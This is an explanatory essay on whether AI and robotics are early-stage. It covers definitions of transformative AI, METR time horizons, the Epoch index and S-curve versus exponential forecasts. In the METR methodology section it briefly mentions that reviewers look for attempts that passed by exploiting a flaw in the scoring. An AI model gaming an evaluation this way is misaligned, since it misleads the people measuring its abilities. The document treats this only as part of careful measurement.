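# Are AI and robotics at an early stage? Judging how far capability trends will carry

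## What it means to call AI and robotics early-stage

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do work that would otherwise require human thought, such as translating a contract or writing a program. Robotics is the engineering of machines that sense their surroundings and physically act on them. The two fields increasingly overlap because many robot makers now control their machines with the same kind of trained software that runs chatbots. Economists and engineers disagree about how much either field will change the economy. Some think a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution could come within a decade or so, while others expect an effect closer to that of the personal computer, or smaller.

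Optimists and sceptics may both call AI and robotics "early-stage". Optimists tend to mean that the large effects are still to come, while sceptics tend to mean that the products do not work well yet. Evidence for one of these claims is often not evidence for the other.

### Capability, adoption and economic effect

A technology is early in capability if it will eventually do much more than it does today. It is early in adoption if many more people and firms will use it, and early in economic effect if most of its effect on output, wages and jobs is still to come. *Beyond the AI Hype*, an assessment by the European think tank CFG, sorts the evidence on AI in much the same way. The distinction matters because a technology can be late in one sense and early in another.

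An industrial robot arm bolted to a factory floor is a mature machine only if we define its task narrowly. When it repeats a programmed motion, such as a weld, on parts that arrive in the same position every time, it has little left to gain in speed or accuracy. Yet factories installed over 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11% more than the year before, and the number in operation rose 9% to a record 5 million, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, a release from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR). The federation expects 806,000 installations a year by 2029 and sees no sign that long-term growth is ending, according to CursDeGuvernare's *Peste 5 mil. de roboți industriali activi în fabrici, la nivel global*. It expects this growth partly because better vision, sensors and software keep widening the range of jobs an arm can do.

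A general-purpose robot, such as the familiar humanoid, is meant to do many physical jobs in places that haven't been set up for it. Makers sold only about 7,000 humanoids for industrial and professional use in 2025, according to DCNews' *Peste cinci milioane de roboți industriali lucrează deja*. Customers bought many of those to generate training data rather than to do a job, and the carmakers testing them usually run fewer than ten each. Adoption and its economic effect have therefore barely begun. It is harder to say whether these robots are also early in capability, because that depends on how good they will get.

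Whether firms' adoption of AI looks advanced or early depends on the measure. The consultancy McKinsey found that 78% of firms use AI in at least one function but barely 1% consider their rollout mature, according to Santander's *The macroeconomic effects of artificial intelligence*.

### What would count as transformative

Some writers measure AI's economic effect by a growth rate. In *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) set the threshold at 30% annual growth in world output, compared with about 3% since 1900. His colleague Ajeya Cotra used a similar range, 20–30%, to define "transformative AI".

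Both rates describe exponential growth, in which a quantity grows by the same percentage every period and so doubles at regular intervals. At 3% a year an economy doubles in about 23 years, and at 30% in under three. Over a decade the first economy grows by about a third and the second becomes nearly fourteen times as large. On an ordinary chart of such growth, the latest values dwarf everything before them, so analysts often use a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances represent equal multiplications (1, 10, 100) instead of equal additions. Exponential growth then appears as a straight line, and faster growth as a steeper one. But a small bend near the end of the line can represent a very large difference in the actual quantity.

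A second growth-rate definition uses total factor productivity (TFP). TFP growth is the output growth left after subtracting what extra labour and capital explain, which RAND describes as a "residual". Suppose output grows by 3% in a year. If capital also grew by 3% and earns 40% of all income, it accounts for 1.2 percentage points. If hours worked grew by 1% and labour earns the other 60%, they account for 0.6 points. The remaining 1.2 points are TFP growth, which means the same workers and machines produced more through better methods or technology. TFP matters because productivity growth limits how fast material living standards can rise, as the economist Chad Syverson argues in *Understanding AI and Productivity*.

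Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2025), in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, define "transformative AI" as AI that raises TFP growth to at least three to five times its historical average, as Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports. If the average is about 1% a year, the threshold is 3–5%. An economy could comfortably exceed this threshold and still fall far short of Davidson's, so two people who both predict "transformative AI" may expect very different outcomes.

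The other family of definitions uses the Industrial Revolution as a benchmark. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Holden Karnofsky (2016) defined transformative AI as AI that causes a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. In *Tracking the economic singularity*, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which Brynjolfsson directs, requires a change at least as significant as the Industrial Revolution that also happens in a vastly shorter time. The lab's leading example is an economy in which a shortage of labour no longer limits output.

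Readers tend to underestimate how large a change "transformative AI" refers to. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser complained that the term reminds people of the "fourth industrial revolution" of business conferences, which usually means something much smaller. Muehlhauser charted six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history, and the change after the Industrial Revolution was larger than the change from the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. Electricity does not reach this level by itself. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) classes it as a general-purpose technology, one that spreads widely, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. The paper distinguishes such technologies from those that change one domain in a practically irreversible way,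 as nuclear weapons changed war, and from those that change the whole trajectory of human life. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also object that nobody has specified what "comparable to the industrial revolution" requires.

In Davidson's history of growth, world output took hundreds of years to double before about 1700, but only 20 to 30 years by 1900. Growth had sped up around tenfold, and reaching 30% a year would take roughly another tenfold increase. By this rough comparison, the 30% test and the likeness test require a similar jump. Statisticians can check the growth rate, though only after the event, and official output figures miss some gains, such as those from free digital services. The historical comparison covers more of what people care about but relies more on judgement. From here on, transformative change means an economic change at least as large as the Industrial Revolution,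 whatever its speed.

Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2024), in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, point out a problem with measuring AI by the share of human tasks it can do, which is that people take up new tasks as machines take over old ones. Machines have probably absorbed more than 80% of what people did for work in 1800. The problem applies to the investor Vinod Khosla's proposed threshold of 80% of the tasks in 80% of jobs. Karnofsky's more detailed definition avoids it by fixing a date. One way to meet his definition is for AI to be capable of the tasks that made up most full-time jobs, or over half of world wages, in 2016, at a cost similar to that of human workers. Because this tests capability and price, a system could pass before any firm had reorganised around it, and so before it had any economic effect.

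### Why "early" is a claim about the future

In each of the three senses, "early" compares a present level with an eventual one. Observers can measure the present level, at least roughly, but have to infer the eventual one. Five million factory robots is an early figure if the world will eventually use fifty million, but a late one if the total will level off at six million.

A trend that shows no slowdown, falling prices and a long list of untried uses each make it more likely that a technology is at an early stage, but they don't establish how far it can improve. The cruising speed of airliners, for example, rose for decades up to the first big jets of the late 1950s. An observer in 1960 could reasonably have called air travel early. Passenger numbers did keep growing, but cruising speed has hardly changed since, except for Concorde.

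Theory and history can add little, according to *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023), which calls it nearly impossible to predict how much growth an early-stage technology will bring and uses scenarios instead. That seems slightly too pessimistic, because the record of earlier technologies gives a starting point. According to *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), those technologies kept income per person growing at about 2% a year in the United States and other rich countries, without noticeably speeding it up. If AI belongs with them, explosive growth is unlikely.

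The same paper rejects that conclusion for AI able to do most or all human work cheaply, because labour is a main driver of output and, unlike machinery, cannot be expanded just by reinvesting what the economy produces. AI that substitutes for workers would remove that limit, and most standard growth models then allow growth to accelerate sharply. Relying on the historical comparison therefore requires a judgement about how capable AI will eventually become.

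### The main positions

Four views recur in the debate.

- AI could transform the economy within years, faster than institutions can adjust. The organisers of the July 2026 statement "We Must Act Now" treat this as a serious possibility, and some company heads have been bolder: in late 2024 Dario Amodei of the AI developer Anthropic expected transformative AI by 2027 or sooner, according to NBER's *The Economics of Transformative AI*.
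- AI is a normal technology, and its effects will take decades to spread because organisations change slowly however fast the software improves. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, are the best-known proponents.
- AI will be useful, but on too few tasks and with too small a saving on each to add much in total. The economist Daron Acemoglu of MIT is the leading advocate, and on conservative assumptions of this kind US TFP rises by only about 0.7% over a whole decade, according to Santander.
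- Capability will level off before AI can do most paid work, because present methods have limits that more computing power will not remove. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued this about current AI in general, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun about systems built on language alone.

These views are partly compatible. A technology can spread slowly and still have a very large effect eventually, as electricity did, and someone who expects capability to plateau may still think that existing systems are early in adoption.

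The July statement shows how much overlap is possible. Brynjolfsson, Agrawal and Korinek organised it with Tom Cunningham of METR, a group that measures AI capabilities. It appeared on 13 July with more than 200 signatures, including 16 from Nobel laureates, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Within days the total was approaching 2,000, and signatories ranged from Paul Krugman on the left to Niall Ferguson and Tyler Cowen on the right, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). They wrote that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and that this "could" drive a transformation larger and much faster than the Industrial Revolution. They called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to prepare for it and to steer AI towards complementing people.

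The statement's 2,000 signatories did not necessarily forecast transformation. Silicon Canals noted that the text contains no employment forecast and no timetable for particular capabilities, and someone who puts the chance of transformation at one in twenty could honestly sign it. LeCun signed, and so did Acemoglu, whom Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘We are driving in the fog’*, calls the field's most rigorous sceptic of AI productivity claims. Acemoglu said he signed because the industry needs redirecting away from displacing workers, a policy view that is compatible with either small or large gains. The attack on the statement by John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution was also about policy. He objected that governments would be steering a technology they do not understand.

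Some signatories also work for AI companies, though they signed in their own names. Korinek, for example, is on leave from the University of Virginia to lead research on the economics of transformative AI at Anthropic (Buie-Moltz, 2026, *UVA Darden Professor Helps Organize National Statement on AI and the Economy*). These signatories may be better informed, and they certainly have a stake in the outcome. The statement is good evidence that a broad group of economists thinks the possibility deserves preparation, but weak evidence of how likely it is.

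### Where AI and robots stand in December 2026

The leading AI systems now work as agents, which means they pursue a goal through many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment, without a person directing each step. Agents often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has proved theorems that had been open for decades. Robots that can handle unfamiliar places and objects are still rare in workplaces. The economy as a whole has changed much less than the software. In July the Stanford Digital Economy Lab found "no decisive evidence of transformation" across 12 indicators, with output, total factor productivity and labour productivity all growing at about their usual rates. It rated two indicators as strong evidence: capital's share of income and the weight of software and research in business assets. Both were rising before the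 current systems existed, and the lab's method counts a continuing trend as evidence, so neither rating indicates a break from the earlier trend. In August the lab reported no widespread displacement of workers, but it did find an employment gap of 19% for young workers in occupations exposed to AI.

### From a test score to a changed economy

Each of the four views has to explain why software is changing quickly while economic statistics remain steady. Drawing conclusions about the economy from progress in software takes a series of inferences, and each can fail separately.

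1. Researchers measure what AI can do, mostly with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which allows comparison between systems and over time. High scores may overstate how well a system copes with untidy real work.
2. Forecasters extend the measured trend. This requires a view on what has driven progress, chiefly computing power, data and better methods, and on whether the supply will last.
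3. Ability has to become paid work. The quantity of interest is economic reach, the share of paid work that a technology could do at a competitive cost. For physical jobs that depends on robots, whose progress need not follow that of software.
4. Automated work has to become growth. A few tasks that stay slow or costly can hold back everything that depends on them.
5. Firms have to adopt the technology and reorganise around it, which determines when any effect shows up in the statistics.
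6. Someone has to put probabilities on the whole sequence.

Much of the economic research starts partway down this list. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek asked contributors to a 2025 conference to assume that AI far beyond today's already existed and to work out what would follow, as they describe in *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*. Even on that assumption, one contributor, Ben Jones, found that physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption would limit the pace of innovation. Such results are conditional forecasts, which predict one outcome on the assumption that another has happened, and they are not evidence for the assumption itself.

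The probabilities of the conditions also multiply. In 2021 Davidson estimated an over 30% chance that human-level AI would arrive in time to produce explosive growth this century, and an over one-third chance of such growth if it did. Multiplying these gives a probability of at least 10%. A reader who accepts the second figure but raises the first to 90% gets 30%, without changing any views about economics.

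## How AI capability is measured

Most benchmarks report the percentage of tasks that a system gets right. Percentages are easy to collect but hard to compare, because 60% on a hard test can reflect more ability than 90% on an easy one. They also become uninformative once a test is saturated, meaning it has too few tasks hard enough to measure the best systems. METR tries to get around these problems by translating results into human working time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, combines many tests into a single index.

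### From timed tasks to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's measure, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, where length is the time the task takes a skilled human.

METR therefore has to find out how long each task takes a person. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to finish the tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives a very slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. Where it has no reliable human time, it uses an expert's estimate.

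These times are rough. By METR's analysis, about 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four. The longest tasks depend most on estimates, since METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the sample of people is also tiny and biased. That is a serious objection to any particular horizon, but less so to the trend. If every task time were 50% too long, every horizon would be 50% too long and the doubling time would stay the same. The trend would be distorted only if the errors were worse for long tasks than for short ones. METR's Tom Cunningham has raised this concern about the speed-up in 2025.

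The AI model then attempts the same tasks. METR connects it to a "scaffold", software that lets it use tools and work through many steps, and uses a small separate group of tasks to adjust this set-up. The model makes six independent attempts at each task in the main suite, and METR scores each attempt as a pass or a fail. Reviewers also look for attempts that passed by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

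The last step is to fit a curve to the passes and failures:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and p is σ(0), or 50%. With natural logarithms, the odds of success equal (h/t)^β. METR picks the h and β that make the observed results most likely, giving less weight to each task that belongs to a large family of similar ones. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

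### A worked example

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The 50% horizon is 10.7 times the 80% one, so 10.7^β must equal 4, and β is log 4 / log 10.7, or about 0.58.

For a one-hour task, h/t is 289/60, or 4.8. Raising that to the power 0.58 gives odds of about 2.5 to one, a 71% chance of success. For an eight-hour task, the chance is 43%. With this slope, doubling a task's length cuts the odds of success by about a third, so the chance of success falls gradually, with no sudden drop at any length.

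On the same curve, Opus 4.5 fails about one in 28 tasks that take a person one minute. Part of that failure rate is an artefact. METR found that a few odd failures on very easy tasks can flatten the whole curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. When a METR researcher altered the data for the later Claude Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better. Until March 2026, a mistake in METR's fitting procedure flattened the curves further, so the wide gap between Opus 4.5's two horizons is probably somewhat exaggerated.

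### The trend and its error bars

Horizons have doubled about every seven months since 2019, and faster recently. After enlarging its suite from 170 tasks to 228, METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Over a year, a seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by about 3.3, a 131-day doubling time by about 7, and an 89-day doubling time by about 17.

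The choice of tasks affects these rates. On the old suite, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line between them steeper. METR thinks the enlarged suite is better but accepts that it measures something slightly different.

The table gives METR's estimates on that suite. The first four rows predate the March 2026 correction, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The Opus 4.6 figures are from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

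| Model | Announced | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 16 hours or more | 8.5 to 55 hours |

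METR calculates the intervals by bootstrapping. It draws a new sample at random from its own task families, tasks and attempts, fits the curve again, and repeats this many times. The middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the interval. A wide interval means that the estimate depends heavily on which tasks are in the suite. For Opus 4.5 the original interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and one of the method's main authors, writing for METR, had no idea whether the "true" figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. The model's chance of success on shorter tasks is less uncertain. If we hold β fixed, the two ends of the interval imply a 59% and an 85% chance of success on a one-hour task.

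The error bars don't capture every source of error. According to METR, allowing for noise in the human completion times might cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 25–40%, and dropping the publicly available tasks would cut it from 12 hours to about seven. Most of the reasonable changes METR tried lowered the newest models' 50% horizons. But at a doubling time of under four months, a 40% cut equals less than three months of progress. Horizons are therefore much better for telling whether AI has improved tenfold than for ranking two models released a few weeks apart, which they do poorly.

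### When the tasks run out

To estimate a model's 50% horizon, METR needs many tasks that the model fails, and by spring 2026 it had too few. Only five of its 228 tasks were as long as the 16-hour horizon it estimated for Claude Mythos Preview. When METR added that model in May, it also posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Lee had already pointed out that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could have been a statistical artefact, given error bars as wide as those for Opus 4.6.

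Gary Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* responded to the alarm over Mythos by arguing that the suite still had plenty of room to measure progress at 80% or 95% success. The 80% horizon was indeed much shorter than the 50% one, at about four hours. But METR derives both horizons from the same two-parameter curve, so the 80% figure is not an independent check on the 50% figure.

On 20 November 2026 METR published new results, which include much longer tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that on these tasks recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish work that takes a person about a working week, and that the current doubling time is roughly 3.6 months. The fast trend therefore held on harder tasks, which counts against the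 idea that it was only an artefact of the old task suite.

METR also added open-ended tasks that call for judgement, and the models did worse on these. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Results like these are hard to express as a time horizon because the method needs a clear pass or fail.

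Another of METR's newer measures, the "expenditure horizon", is based on cost rather than on whether a model passes or fails a task. It is the budget at which a person and an AI would achieve the same improvement. On smaller budgets, the AI would achieve more. METR tried this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where it estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models had horizons between $0 and $3,300, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, and the best two, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%. One contest is weak evidence for any general claim, and METR calls its figure for human costs very uncertain. Still, a measure in dollars is closer to economic reach than a measure in hours, because economic reach depends on price.

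### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI deals with saturation by combining scores from several benchmarks. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) assigns each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The model's expected score on a benchmark is σ(α(C − D)), where σ is the same S-shaped function that METR uses. Epoch infers a benchmark's difficulty from the scores, whereas METR times people.

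Suppose a model from 2023 scores 50% on a school maths test and 0% on a research-level one, while a model from 2026 scores 99% and 50%. Neither test alone is enough to compare the two models well. But models released in between have taken both tests, and their results show how much harder the research-level test is. The index uses many such overlaps to place old and new models on one scale.

Epoch set the scale by convention, assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, much as the Celsius scale assigned 0 and 100 to the freezing and boiling points of water. Zero therefore does not mean "no ability", and a model at 150 is not 15% more capable than one at 130. Ten extra points multiply the odds of success on a given benchmark by a fixed factor, but the factor differs between benchmarks, and the gain in useful work could be large or negligible.

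Comparing speeds on such a scale makes sense because the arbitrary unit cancels out. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR used Anthropic's internal index to estimate that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

Analysts also convert the index into time horizons. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, among the models METR tested, the 80% horizon doubled with about every five ECI points. By that rule, a 20-point difference would mean four doublings, or tasks 16 times as long. The rule is a correlation found on software tasks in one sample of models, and Naam argues that the horizons it produces are far too long for real work.

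The two measures can give different impressions of the same model. Mythos Preview looked like a leap on METR's chart, but Marcus notes that it was close to the existing trend on the ECI. One plausible explanation is that METR's suite consists mainly of software tasks, where Mythos was especially strong, while the ECI averages over a wider range of skills. METR's result is more relevant to the automation of programming, and the ECI is more relevant to the whole economy, though it too includes only what benchmark makers have found a way to score.

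### Differences between domains

An average hides how uneven AI's abilities are. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the horizon method to nine existing benchmarks. Software, competition maths and science questions had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every two to six months. Horizons for visual computer use, in which the AI operates a screen with a mouse and keyboard, were 40 to 100 times shorter. In one of these tests, the developers had traced 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks.

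The levels describe models from early 2025 and are now out of date, but the growth rates may hold for longer. Computer use trailed software by a factor of 40 to 100 but was improving about as fast. That gap is between five and seven doublings, or about two years at four months per doubling. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving system doubled only about every 20 months, and at that rate it would fall further behind software each year. No domain showed growth slower than exponential, but the study mainly covered fields where AI is relatively good. It included hardly anything resembling management or nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

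In some domains a time horizon has no clear meaning, because longer tasks are not reliably harder. Models answered questions about hour-long videos almost as well as questions about short ones. In a test built from freelance programming jobs, a job's price did not predict whether the AI could do it, and METR's researchers do not know why.

Success also varies a great deal within a single occupation. In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI estimated in late 2026 that its agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but on only 35% of those that involved launching it. Across all its research tasks of two to four hours, the rate was 46%, up from 23% in March. Models from the same period have a much longer time horizon on METR's clean test tasks.

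### What a horizon does not mean

A five-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks an AI can complete, measured by how long they take humans. It is often misread as the length of time an AI can work alone. METR finds that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a five-hour task may take an agent much less time. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task.

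A 50% success rate for tasks of a given length is also an average, and the rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A user who learns which tasks the model completes reliably can therefore do better than 50%.

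Time horizons cannot be converted into a share of jobs automated. The human task times METR uses are closer to those of a new hire than to those of an employee who already knows the project, so an AI with an eight-hour horizon cannot necessarily do an experienced employee's day of work. Doubling the horizon may halve how often the AI needs help, but it does not halve the need for people, because METR expects the remaining failures to be more complicated and to take more human time to fix.

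Some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, because mistakes are expensive and hard to spot. Opus 4.5's fitted curve would put its 98% horizon at about 22 seconds. That figure is unreliable because it comes from the part of the curve that fits worst, but there is no good replacement for it. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. The suite METR used to measure Mythos Preview had 228 tasks in total.

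## Extending a capability trend into the future

METR's time horizons have risen along a roughly straight line on a logarithmic chart since 2019. Anyone who extends that line has to assume a type of curve. An exponential would keep the line straight, an S-curve would flatten it towards a ceiling, and a faster-than-exponential curve would bend it upwards. All three can closely fit the same data points.

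### Three curves

In the formulas below, y is the level of a capability, such as a time horizon, and t is time in years. The curves differ in how their percentage growth rate behaves. For an exponential, the rate is a constant, k:

y = a·e^(kt)

The level doubles every (ln 2)/k years, so a seven-month doubling time means that k is about 1.2.

An S-curve has a ceiling, L:

y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

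A logistic curve's proportional growth rate is k(1 − y/L), where y is the current level and L is the ceiling. This rate starts close to k and falls towards zero. It is still 99% of k when y is a hundredth of the ceiling, and 50% of k when y is half the ceiling. The curve reaches that halfway level at time m, the inflection point, where its slope stops rising and begins to fall.

The usual faster-than-exponential curve is a hyperbola:

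y = A / (s − t)^q

Here the growth rate is q/(s − t), which rises as t approaches the date s, and the formula gives infinity at s. A physical quantity can't be infinite, so the formula must fail before then. A milder version, y = a·e^(kt + ct²), keeps accelerating but never becomes infinite.

### Why early data cannot reveal a ceiling

Long before the inflection point, the term e^(−k(t − m)) is so large that the 1 beside it hardly matters. The S-curve then almost coincides with an exponential, E = L·e^(k(t − m)). The exact relation between them is

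y = E / (1 + E/L)

so the fraction by which the S-curve falls below its matching exponential is

1 − y/E = (E/L) / (1 + E/L) = y/L

In other words, a technology that has reached 10% of its ceiling is only 10% below the exponential that has no ceiling at all.

| Share of ceiling reached | Exponential is too high by a factor of | Position on the S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 6.6 doubling times before the inflection point |
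| 10% | 1.1 | 3.2 before |
| 25% | 1.3 | 1.6 before |
| 50% | 2 | at the inflection point |
| 67% | 3 | 1 after |
| 80% | 5 | 2 after |

Measurements of AI are too rough to show the gap in the first few rows. On METR's enlarged test suite, the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from about half the central estimate to a little over twice it. An error that large hides the gap between the curve and its matching exponential until the inflection point. Measuring many models reduces the error, but nobody knows the matching exponential in advance. It has to be fitted to the data, and the fit will shift slightly to follow any bend, which hides part of the bend.

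Only errors that differ between models can hide a bend in the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, including the uncertainty in human task times. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The analysis could not test whether METR had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, a bias that could alter the doubling time.

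METR gives two reasons for not fitting an S-curve. It has seen no sign of growth slowing, and when the data cover only the early part of an S-curve, small differences in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling. The second reason is sound, but it weakens the first. If no slowdown is visible and the errors are about a factor of two, the data show only that the ceiling is more than about twice the present level. At a doubling time of four months, the data therefore support only about four more months of growth. Any confidence beyond that has to come from knowing what drives the trend, or from assumptions about trends in general.

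### The argument that growth had already begun to slow

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, published in February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted an S-curve to METR's data and found an inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months earlier. They used the 15 models that had been the best of their time, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. METR had previously reported that an S-curve fit put the inflection point far in the future. The researchers wanted to show that the exponential forecast was fragile, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own, and they accepted that continued exponential growth was plausible.

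They also proposed a reason for a slowdown. Their second model multiplies two abilities:

h = γ₁ · B · (1 + γ₂ · R)

Here h is the time horizon, B is the base model's ability, and R is the ability added by training it to reason step by step before answering. Such training began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, and R is zero for models without it. The γs are constants. If B and R each follow an S-curve, the best fit puts the inflection point for B in November 2024 and for R in June 2026. On this account, base models were already levelling off when reasoning training began, and the added reasoning ability kept the total rising. Growth would then fade unless another advance of similar size followed.

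Ge and colleagues compared their models by mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between fitted and measured horizons. The square root of each figure gives the model's typical error in minutes.

| Model | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simple S-curve | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both S-curves | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
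| Base and reasoning, both flexible curves (splines) | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both exponentials | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

The ranking mostly reflects how each curve was fitted, so it isn't strong support for S-curves. The simple S-curve was fitted to minimise the same error used in the ranking, measured in raw minutes. METR's exponential minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon, and the two-part models maximise the likelihood of the passes and failures on individual tasks. The S-curves also have more adjustable parameters than METR's line, and all the curves are scored on the same 15 models used to fit them. Ge and colleagues acknowledge all of this and call the comparison unfair.

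A trend fitted to horizons in minutes follows the last few models closely and almost ignores the first five years. Missing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173-minute horizon by 10% adds about 300 to the sum of squared errors, while predicting a horizon of zero for GPT-4, which METR then put at 5.4 minutes, adds only 29. If the fit uses logarithms, a miss by a factor of two adds the same amount to the sum for any model. Logarithms are the more natural choice because METR's measurement errors are roughly proportional to the horizon.

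They also remove most of the apparent slowdown. From o3 in April 2025 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, the horizon grew from 94 to 173 minutes, a doubling time of about eight months, which is close to the long-run figure of seven. A straight line in minutes and an exponential are nearly impossible to tell apart over less than one doubling.

### Testing the implied ceiling

An S-curve's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point, so the simple fit implies a specific limit. METR (2026) lists o3 at 94 minutes and Grok 4, released in July 2025, at 109. Interpolating between them gives about 103 minutes on 6 June, the inflection date, which puts the ceiling at about 205 minutes, or 3.4 hours. The fitted curve may not pass between those two points, but it typically misses the data by only five minutes, so the ceiling is unlikely to be off by more than about 20 minutes.

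A curve with that ceiling fits the early models badly. If it is steep enough to match the 2025 models, it puts GPT-4's horizon at under a minute, which is at least five times too short.

The paper's ceiling did no better on later models. METR had already measured Claude Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes on the same task suite in December 2025, but the paper's data stop one model earlier. That result alone does not refute the ceiling, because its interval extends down to 110 minutes. Most later measurements use METR's enlarged suite, which raised some 2025 horizons by up to 55%, so a generous conversion puts the ceiling at about 5.3 hours. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, three models released between December 2025 and March 2026 scored between 5.7 and 6.4 hours, with intervals that include the converted ceiling. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 12 hours, and the bottom of its interval was right at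 the converted ceiling. The April measurement of Claude Mythos Preview does refute the ceiling, because even the bottom of its interval was 8.5 hours.

The two-part model is harder to dismiss, because its forecast stays close to METR's seven-month exponential until July 2026, when that exponential reaches roughly five hours. Reasoning ability can at most double after its inflection point, which suggests a ceiling of around ten hours, or somewhat more if base models still had room to improve. In November METR found that recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The tasks were new, so the comparison is inexact, but the choice of tasks alone can't explain a fourfold excess. Reasoning may still level off eventually, but not at the date and height this fit predicts.

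*Position*, the version for the machine-learning conference ICML, states more bluntly in its title that AI capabilities are not increasing exponentially. It also calls for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts. The later measurements provide one, and they contradicted the paper's own curve.

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander ranked the paper first in a list of mistaken predictions of a plateau. The runners-up were years of energy forecasts that had solar power levelling off, and United Nations projections that repeatedly showed birth rates stabilising while they continued to fall. Alexander agrees that every exponential ends, but he objects that people predict the end for whenever they happen to be looking, without a model of what will cause it.

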